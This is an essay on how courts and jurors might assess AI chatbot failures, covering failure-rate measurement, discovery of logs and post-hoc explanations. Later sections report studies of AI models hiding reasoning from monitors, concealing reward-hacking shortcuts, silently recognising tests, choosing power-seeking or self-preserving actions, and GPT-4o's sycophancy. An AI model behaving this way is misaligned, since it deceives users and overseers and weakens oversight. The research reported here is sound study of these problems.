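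Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate how far a developer could have foreseen its AI hacking hundreds of bank accounts, and how much blame the developer deserved, on scales from 0 to 100. In one version of the story, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested it properly.

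| Developer's conduct | Foreseeability | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed the danger, released anyway | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| Tests were inadequate | 61.7 | 82.2 |

People thought the developer that skipped proper testing was less able to foresee the hacking, but they blamed it about as much. This suggests that not knowing its failure rate may not protect a company from blame. However, the user also differed between the two versions. He told the AI to break into the accounts in the first, but only asked it to make money quickly in the second. A criminal user could have drawn blame away from the developer.

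The foreseeability ratings also come only from people who knew about the hacking. The second version told them that experts said better testing could have anticipated the failure. Without ratings from people who read about the developer but not the hacking, nobody can tell how much of the 61.7 is due to hindsight.

### Do people judge machines by their results?

If people judge machines more by results than they judge humans, outcome bias should be a bigger problem for an AI company than for a pharmacist who gives the same bad advice. César Hidalgo and colleagues proposed this difference in *How Humans Judge Machines*, which compares Americans' reactions to human and machine actions across dozens of scenarios. They found that people judged machines largely by the harm they perceived, but also considered what a person seemed to intend when judging humans. According to Scientific American's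 *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, this explains why people judge machines more harshly for accidents, where a human could plead good intentions.

Other experiments do not fit this rule well. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, an employee, a company or a robot that manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. In some versions, a dry season left the pollution concentrated and many people fell ill. In others, heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill. Because only the weather caused this difference, the design isolates the effect of the outcome.

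People's judgments of wrongness depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on whether anyone fell ill. They also blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't, the reverse of what Hidalgo's rule implies. Stuart and Kneer's explanation, according to *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), is that a bad outcome makes people look for a human to hold responsible, such as the robot's creator. If that is correct, harm could make jurors more lenient towards a chatbot and harsher towards the company that built it.

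In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, people rated decisions as fairer when they turned out well, and it did not matter whether an algorithm or a human had made them. Knowing the outcome can clearly affect how people judge decisions that involve machines, but the evidence conflicts on whether the effect is larger than it is for human decisions.

People seem to generalize more readily from one AI's failure than from one person's. In one of Manoli and colleagues' experiments, 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, who was either an AI or a human. In the harmful version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. The AI's act lowered people's moral opinion of AIs in general, but the same act by a human did not lower their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Chiara Longoni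 and colleagues on errors in government welfare programs, in which an AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people.

A juror who generalizes this way might treat a single transcript as typical of what the chatbot says. Some generalization is reasonable because copies of a model share their weights, whereas one pharmacist's carelessness is little evidence about another's. Distrusting one company's chatbot because a rival's failed is much less reasonable. Manoli and colleagues measured people's moral opinions, not their estimates of error rates, so the results can't show whether one bad answer leads people to overestimate how often a chatbot fails.

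### The missing experiment

Bernstein and colleagues' brain-bleed result is the best evidence that a jury's verdict can depend on whether it hears a failure rate. But disclosing the rate may not help a chatbot company as it helped the doctor in that case. There, the error rate described a tool that the doctor on trial had disagreed with. In the blood-thinner case, the rate describes the company's own product, and jurors may take it as an admission that the company knew people would get hurt.

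The radiology experiments also do not measure hindsight bias, because all the participants knew that the patient had suffered. To measure it, researchers would have to combine the error rates with Kamin and Rachlinski's comparison of a planning hearing and a trial.

In such an experiment, all participants would read the same file about a chatbot that will answer a billion queries a year. The file would include a dangerous answer about a blood thinner and a painkiller that the company's testers saw before release, and the price of a second model that would check every answer. Half the participants would act as a safety committee and decide before release whether reasonable care requires the check. The other half would act as jurors and also learn that the company released the chatbot without the check and that a user who received the same answer was hospitalized. Randomly selected participants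 in each half would be told that the failure rate is one in a hundred million.

| Share who say the check was required | One transcript | Transcript and failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, before release | A | B |
| Jurors, after the injury | C | D |

C minus A is the effect of knowing about the injury when people have only the transcript. D minus B is the same effect when they also know the failure rate, and it would be mostly outcome bias if they believe that rate. If D minus B is much smaller than C minus A, courts would have a good reason to insist on hearing failure rates.

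Putting the chatbot's answer in the testers' log lets the committee and the jurors read the same transcript. Otherwise the jurors would know something about the chatbot that the committee didn't, and any difference between their judgments could come from reasonable use of that information rather than hindsight bias. The drawback is that the company in this experiment has had a warning, which the company in the original case may not have had.

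The researchers would also need to answer Hedden's argument that an injury can be a good reason to raise one's estimate of the risk. They could tell another set of participants that the chatbot fails either once in a hundred million queries or once in a million, and that the two rates are equally likely, then ask which is more probable. The jurors in this set would learn only that at least one user had been hurt during the year. If failures are independent, such an injury was almost certain at either rate, so the jurors' answers should match the committee's. If the jurors favoured the higher rate more than the committee did, the difference would be bias.

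The experiment would need more people than most of those above. If knowing about the injury raised the share who demand the check by 20 percentage points, and disclosing the rate removed that effect, researchers would need about 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If disclosure only halved the effect, they would need about 3,100.

A few additions would test other parts of the claim. Telling some participants that the rate is "one in a hundred million queries" and others that it is "about ten users a year" would show whether the scale of a deployment changes verdicts when the risk is identical. Telling some that the answer was a random draw and others that engineers had traced it to bad training data would test causal model theory on an AI failure for the first time. In another version, the user could show the chatbot's answer to a pharmacist and never take the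 painkiller, so jurors would judge the same failure without an injury. Replacing the chatbot with a telephone line staffed by pharmacists who make the same mistake equally often would show whether people blame a maker for its machine's errors more than they blame an employer for its employees' errors.

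## Measuring failure rates before release and in use

A jury can consider a failure rate only if someone has measured it. Measurement also helps show whether a failure was foreseeable, because a careful company would have anticipated a failure that ordinary testing reveals. But ordinary testing reveals little about very rare failures.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the company in the blood-thinner case tried 10,000 typical queries before release and got no dangerous answers. If the failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

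p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000.

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. In general, n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A chatbot that failed 3 times in 10,000 would give 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries.

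The clean result is also almost no evidence that the developer was careful. A chatbot that fails once in a hundred million queries has a 99.99% chance of producing it, and one that fails once in a million, the careless developer's rate in the earlier example, still has a 99% chance. Ruling out any rate above one in a hundred million would take about 300 million clean tests.

Testing only the topic where the chatbot fails takes far fewer questions. The chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 questions about drug combinations like the man's, so 300,000 such questions would have a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. If generating and grading an answer costs a cent, that test costs $3,000. But the company didn't know which topic would produce dangerous answers. Testing 5,000 topics equally thoroughly would take 1.5 billion answers, more than the chatbot gives in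 a year, and cost $15 million. Hindsight makes the $3,000 test look obvious, though a careful company would have had good reason to start with prescription drugs.

The rule of three also assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask and that the graders recognize every dangerous answer. If the graders miss half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

### Asking the same question many times

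Most safety tests put each question to a model only once or a few times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperature settings. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time.

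Some of this variation came from the measurement. The share of requests to Llama that changed label was 27.3% with one AI judge and 32% with another. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, between 5% and 12% of requests changed label across five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and partly to inconsistent judging.

A changed label doesn't always mean a dangerous answer, because a shift from refusal to a partial answer also counts as a change. Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent, but full compliance was rarest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold for stability.

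Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, which were already in public use. In March 2026 they asked each chatbot 30 questions related to suicide, repeating each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own products. An AI classifier then sorted the 30,000 responses into direct answers and everything else, such as refusals and referrals to a crisis line.

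That gives 300 combinations of question, chatbot and means of access. In 78 of them, the 100 runs included both direct and indirect answers. A few of these mixed results could be classifier errors, since the classifier disagreed with human coders on 3.7% of a sample. But in 37 combinations, each kind of answer made up at least a tenth of the runs, which is harder to explain by classifier error. A single transcript from one of those 37 could easily mislead a reader about how the chatbot usually answers.

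Direct answers are not necessarily harmful. The classifier counts crisis resources as a direct answer when someone who mentions suicidal thoughts asks for advice, and Cantor and colleagues consider that answer appropriate. Direct answers are more concerning when clinicians had rated the question very high risk. The chatbots directly answered 24.8% of these questions through the API, but only 4.6% through the apps. An engineer who tests the API could therefore badly overstate how often the app fails, and one who tests the app could understate the danger in another company's product that uses the API.

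Neither experiment could detect very rare failures. If a chatbot never answers a question directly in 100 runs, its true rate of direct answers could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from electronics, where engineers use heat and vibration to make weak parts fail sooner. Broadwater instead raises the model's temperature setting and repeats each prompt many times. Models with similar scores on a conventional test had substantially different failure rates. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, so these are not rates of harm. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent. If they aren't, a long run of safe answers is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

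### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Developers can also use repeated sampling to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, the share of repeated samples from one prompt that show a given behaviour. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. To avoid drawing millions of samples, Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful output from the model's token probabilities.

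The researchers then look at the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, because a few of these often account for much of the danger. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Q(1,000) then roughly estimates the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts, and Q(100,000) the highest among 100,000.

The last step is to extrapolate from the prompts in the test to the much larger number that users will send. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to follow the pattern

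−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by a constant factor. In the invented example below, the exponent falls from 6 to 4 in the test, so the forecast keeps dividing it by 1.5.

| Prompts (n) | Elicitation probability Q(n) | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
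| 100 | 10^(−6), or 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^(−4), or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The developer in this example can predict that a large deployment will include prompts that produce the behaviour fairly often, even though nobody has seen the model fail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude, using computer-generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were badly wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous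 mistake because it makes a developer overconfident.

They also forecast how often different instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. These forecasts were accurate too, but they came from multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it gives open-ended answers.

Even a forecast within one order of magnitude may be too imprecise to decide a negligence case. At a rate of one in a hundred million, the chatbot's expected loss is 5 cents a query. A forecast ten times too low makes it half a cent, so the Hand formula doesn't require even the 1-cent check. A forecast ten times too high makes it 50 cents, so the formula also requires the 8-cent check.

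The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries is a millionfold one. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but they had no practical way to check. They assumed that users send the same mix of prompts as testers, which is doubtful if people learn new ways to get around a model's safeguards.

Testers must also decide in advance which behaviour to forecast. A developer that forecasts only chemical and biological misuse would learn nothing about failures involving painkillers. But Jones and colleagues published their method in 2025, so plaintiffs who sue over later models can argue that a careful developer would have tried it on the most obvious dangers.

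### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next response. Because the conversations are real, the test covers the kinds of prompts that users send and is harder for the model to recognize as a test.

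OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5 models in this way and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. The researchers' post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. *The Core Methodology*, a summary of the research, reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

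This is much better than the accuracy to within a factor of ten that Jones and colleagues reported, but OpenAI was forecasting more common behaviours. If a chatbot fails once in a hundred million queries, 1.3 million replayed responses have about a 1.3% chance of including a failure. Finding no failures in a replay of that size would still be compatible with a rate of about 2,300 failures per billion queries.

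Replays also depend on old conversations, so they can't include questions that people begin to ask only because the new model is better. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and those people may ask different questions from everyone else.

### Rates from chatbots in use

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often users show signs of serious distress. About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

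These figures show how many users may be in danger, and they are strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee that vulnerable people would use ChatGPT. But to judge how good ChatGPT's safeguards were, jurors would also need to know how often it gave those people harmful answers, which the figures don't measure.

OpenAI estimates that updates to its model cut the rate of undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these topics, and it behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

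A plaintiff's lawyer would be wrong to apply the remaining 9% to every suicidal user, because OpenAI had chosen the conversations for their high likelihood of causing a failure. The definition of a failure is also uncertain. Clinicians judging whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Errors by the software that finds these conversations can also distort the rates. Suppose that 500 of every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05%, and that a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. For every million messages, it will flag 450 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate.

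If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of real cases detected − false-positive rate).

Here that gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.05%. But the result is sensitive to error in the assumed false-positive rate. If the company believed that rate was 0.05%, it would estimate the true rate at about 0.11%, more than twice the right answer. OpenAI acknowledges the underlying difficulty in a footnote, comparing its system to a highly accurate medical test for a rare disease, which may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

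The problem is worse for the blood-thinner chatbot. A classifier that wrongly flagged only one safe answer in a million would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year and catch at most ten real failures. A few people could read all the flagged answers in a week or so, but they would not see the failures the classifier missed.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, combined classifiers with human review to measure failures in 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations as possibly mentioning suicide or self-harm. The company's safety classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinicians read the other 344. They found 80 real mentions of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot had given the user crisis resources without prompting from the classifier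 in 77 of those cases, but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Those three failures can give very different percentages:

| What the three failures are divided by | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| 800 conversations flagged by the AI judge | 0.38% |
| 80 real mentions that the safety classifier missed | 3.75% |

The first figure is the chance that a random conversation contains a known failure, while the last is how often the chatbot failed when its backup system had also failed. The defence will probably prefer the first and the plaintiff the last. Jurors need to know what a number measures before they can use it.

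Stamatis and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound because clinicians didn't read the 19,200 conversations that the AI judge had not flagged. In the September half of the study, the judge flagged a conversation if it found a concern in any of its four readings, but in the December half it had to find one in three of the four. All three failures came from September. The clinicians may have found none in December partly because the stricter rule sent them fewer doubtful conversations. Even if the review had caught every failure, three failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 44 in 100,000.

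### Samples of logs that courts have ordered

Plaintiffs can seek evidence beyond the failure rates that companies choose to publish. In copyright cases over lyrics and news articles, US courts have made AI companies hand over large samples of their users' conversations. Someone with a negligence claim could ask for the same kind of evidence.

Music publishers sued Anthropic for using their song lyrics and wanted to know how often Claude reproduced them. In March 2025, the magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of prompts with their outputs (Van Keulen, 2025). She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months of records it came from.

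The two sides then disagreed about the size of the sample. According to the *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers wanted 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered one million. Both based their calculations on Anthropic's assumption that 0.006% of the records would be relevant. In its *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California settled on five million.

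| Sample | Relevant records expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer: 1 million | 60 | 25% |
| Court's order: 5 million | 300 | 11.3% |
| Publishers' request: 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% |

The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of relevant records. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. With 300 relevant records, the margin is 11.3%, so the sample would probably contain between 266 and 334 of them.

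The order required half of the five million records to come from the four weeks before the publishers sued, and half from the five months afterwards. If Claude behaved differently in the two periods, combining the halves would give the first four weeks too much weight in the overall rate. An analyst should calculate a rate for each period and weight it by the number of conversations in that period.

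The sample would also be far too small for the blood-thinner case. At a failure rate of one in a hundred million, five million random records have only a 5% chance of containing a dangerous answer. Estimating that rate to within 25% would take about 60 failures, or about six billion records. Collecting all of the year's million questions about drug combinations would work much better, because they should contain about ten dangerous answers. A court that wants to measure a rare harm should ask for logs on the relevant topic as well as a random sample.

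The news organizations suing OpenAI obtained a larger sample. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they first asked for 120 million conversations but accepted an offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of the conversations OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

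OpenAI had objected that the order would invade its users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Stein considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order sufficient protection. A search of the sample might find 200 harmful outputs, but the plaintiffs would also need the other conversations to check whether the search had missed any and to calculate the failure rate.

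The same principle can help an AI company. Before suing Anthropic, the music publishers had investigators try to get lyrics out of Claude, and they relied on nearly 5,000 of the resulting exchanges. Anthropic asked to see the failed attempts too, but the court refused in May 2025, partly because prompts written by lawyers can reveal their legal strategy. The court changed its decision after the publishers chose to use a later investigation as evidence that Claude's safeguards didn't work.

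In November 2025, the court ordered the publishers to disclose how many exchanges in a set of 15,000 came from them or their agents, how many of those prompts had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered Claude's safeguards or otherwise failed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025). The next month, the court ordered the publishers to hand over all the prompts and outputs from the later investigation, including the failures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) supports the ruling with the example that investigators who get lyrics from 1% of their prompts have much weaker evidence than investigators who get them from 100%.

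The rate at which investigators get a model to fail differs from the failure rate among ordinary users, because investigators are trying to make it fail. In the blood-thinner case, an expert who runs the man's prompt 300,000 times can estimate how often the chatbot gets his question wrong, but needs the company's logs to find out how often people ask it.

Logs are useful in a lawsuit only if they still exist when it is filed. Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California has ordered Anthropic to preserve those records. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one example of a one-in-100-million failure, but someone would still have to search the sample to find it.

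### Better measurement makes harm more foreseeable

A measured failure rate can correct the impression that one transcript leaves. A juror who had guessed one failure in a million queries would learn that the true rate is one in 100 million, and the company's decision to reject an 8-cent check would look reasonable again.

But if the company had those records before the injury, they also show that it expected about ten dangerous answers a year, so it can no longer claim that it could not have foreseen such an injury. If the check cost only 1 cent, the company's own measurements would help prove that it was negligent. Good data therefore helps a company's defense only if the company acted sensibly on what it found.

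That gives companies a reason to avoid measuring, as Rane warned. The strategy may not work with jurors, though. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that had skipped proper testing about as much as one that had found the danger and released its system anyway.

Hindsight can also affect how jurors read the measurements, as it can with a log of test answers. If a pre-release report ranked drug combinations 90th of 200 topics by expected harm, jurors would need to see the whole list to judge whether it was reasonable to deal with other topics first.

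Jurors would also need to know when each measurement was made. An expert's tests for the trial can establish the failure rate, but not what the company knew when it released the chatbot. To find a breach, jurors would have to decide that a careful company would have run the $3,000 test on drug combinations before release, without knowing that this was the topic on which someone would be hurt.

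## Explanations of a failure found after the event

Months after the injury, the blood-thinner patient's expert might say she knows why the chatbot gave the dangerous answer. According to causal model theory, hearing a cause makes an outcome look more inevitable. Jurors may then conclude that the company should have found the cause first. But the explanation could be wrong. Even if it is correct, it might apply only to this answer, or depend on a method that did not exist when the company released the chatbot.

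Explanations found after a failure can come from an analysis of the model's internal activity, from reasoning the model wrote before it answered, or from the company's report on what went wrong.

### Tracing an answer through a model

In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used a substitute for parts of the model, built from millions of "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they recorded which features became active and calculated how much each contributed to later features and to the next token. An attribution graph shows the resulting paths from the prompt to that token. A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers removed the weakest connections and grouped related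 features by hand.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is better evidence than the graph because it shows that changing the supposed cause changes the answer.

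The graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even those captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A jury would probably see only a successful graph. If an expert tries 20 versions of the man's question and gets a clear explanation from five, the court should also hear about the other 15.

A graph also explains less about a random failure than it seems to. It might show why the answer about the painkiller had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with "Yes", but not why the random draw produced "Yes" for this man. The same graph would apply equally well to everyone who typed his exact question and got a proper warning.

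Anthropic's team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such translations in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems.

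Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks the field misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but ordinary improvements to the design made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, developers will find it harder to excuse a failure by saying the model was opaque, but they still won't be able to predict which of a billion questions it will get wrong just from knowing what each neuron responds to.

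### Reading a warning into the model's activity

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into text. The method trains two copies of the model together. One turns the activations at a given point into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The better the rebuilt activations match the originals, the higher the pair scores.

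This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

Suppose the tool translates the chatbot's activity just before the dangerous answer as "user takes a blood thinner, risk of bleeding". This could have a strong effect in court, where jurors might well say that the system knew. But a chatbot presumably also represents bleeding internally when it warns a user about it, so the same description would probably appear before almost every safe answer. Its likelihood ratio would then be about 1, so it could not have helped anyone predict which answer was coming.

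Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that after harm has occurred, courts examine how the AI system operates. They would treat its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They would use both to trace the choices of the people who built and used the system, without treating the AI as a legal person. The safety architecture is the better guide to those choices because developers settle much of it before release. Predictive processing is riskier evidence because what a model computed during one conversation doesn't show what any employee knew, or could have known, beforehand.

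### Plausible explanations of a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

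Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI has the same problem. Several widely used methods can produce plausible explanations of what a network has learned even when its weights are still random and it has learned nothing. These include methods that score which parts of the input mattered, that search for a concept in the internal activity, and even some that test causes by experiment.

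An investigator who starts from a known failure is especially likely to mistake a coincidence for an explanation. If she checks 10,000 features for a connection with the dangerous answer, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing connected by coincidence, she should expect ten false leads. One of them may well relate to medicine, and she will be tempted to show that one to the jury.

Explanations can also conflict without any of them being obviously wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could support several interpretations. Each side's expert could therefore present a different cause and support it with tests.

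Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which means stating its uncertainty and comparing it with specific alternatives. A court could apply this idea with fairly little effort by having the expert analyse a mix of dangerous and safe answers without knowing which are which, then apply the same method to a network with random weights. If she finds an equally convincing "cause" for the safe answers or for the random network's output, her explanation of the dangerous answer deserves little weight.

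### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A transcript may include this text, which looks like a candid account of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the text reveals what led to the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced its answer, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

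Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where following hints to wrong answers earned a high score. The model learned to follow them on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These hints were easy to use without much thought. Written reasoning seems to be more revealing when a model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks. A question about two common drugs is not that difficult, so the reasoning before a bad answer could easily leave out its cause. Lindsey reports that the problem may be growing, because Claude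 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

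| Over the course of the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the shortcuts themselves, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

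Google's error also shows that a kind of failure can be foreseeable even when its trigger is not. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that models penalized for writing about cheating can learn to cheat without writing about it. Anyone who knew of that experiment could have predicted the penalty's effect, but it would not have helped them predict that the penalty would reach the reasoning by accident. Whether Google should have caught the accident depends on how carefully it checked its training software.

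Reasoning with no sign of trouble is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot company was careful. A remark such as "I'm not certain this combination is safe" is better evidence against the company, but only if such remarks are much more common before dangerous answers than before safe ones. If the chatbot writes something similar before a tenth of its answers about drugs, the remark would have appeared before 100,000 of the year's million answers about drug combinations, and at most ten of those 100,000 answers would have been dangerous.

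### OpenAI's account of an over-agreeable update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and go along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two reports, which people injured by GPT-4o's replies can cite in lawsuits.

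The two reports give somewhat different explanations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second report describes several changes that had each looked helpful separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal ...". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had found the first report thin but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a computer outage.

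Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI presented the second as an early assessment. OpenAI could test it properly by training the update again without the thumbs data and seeing how much of the flattery remained, but people outside the company can't.

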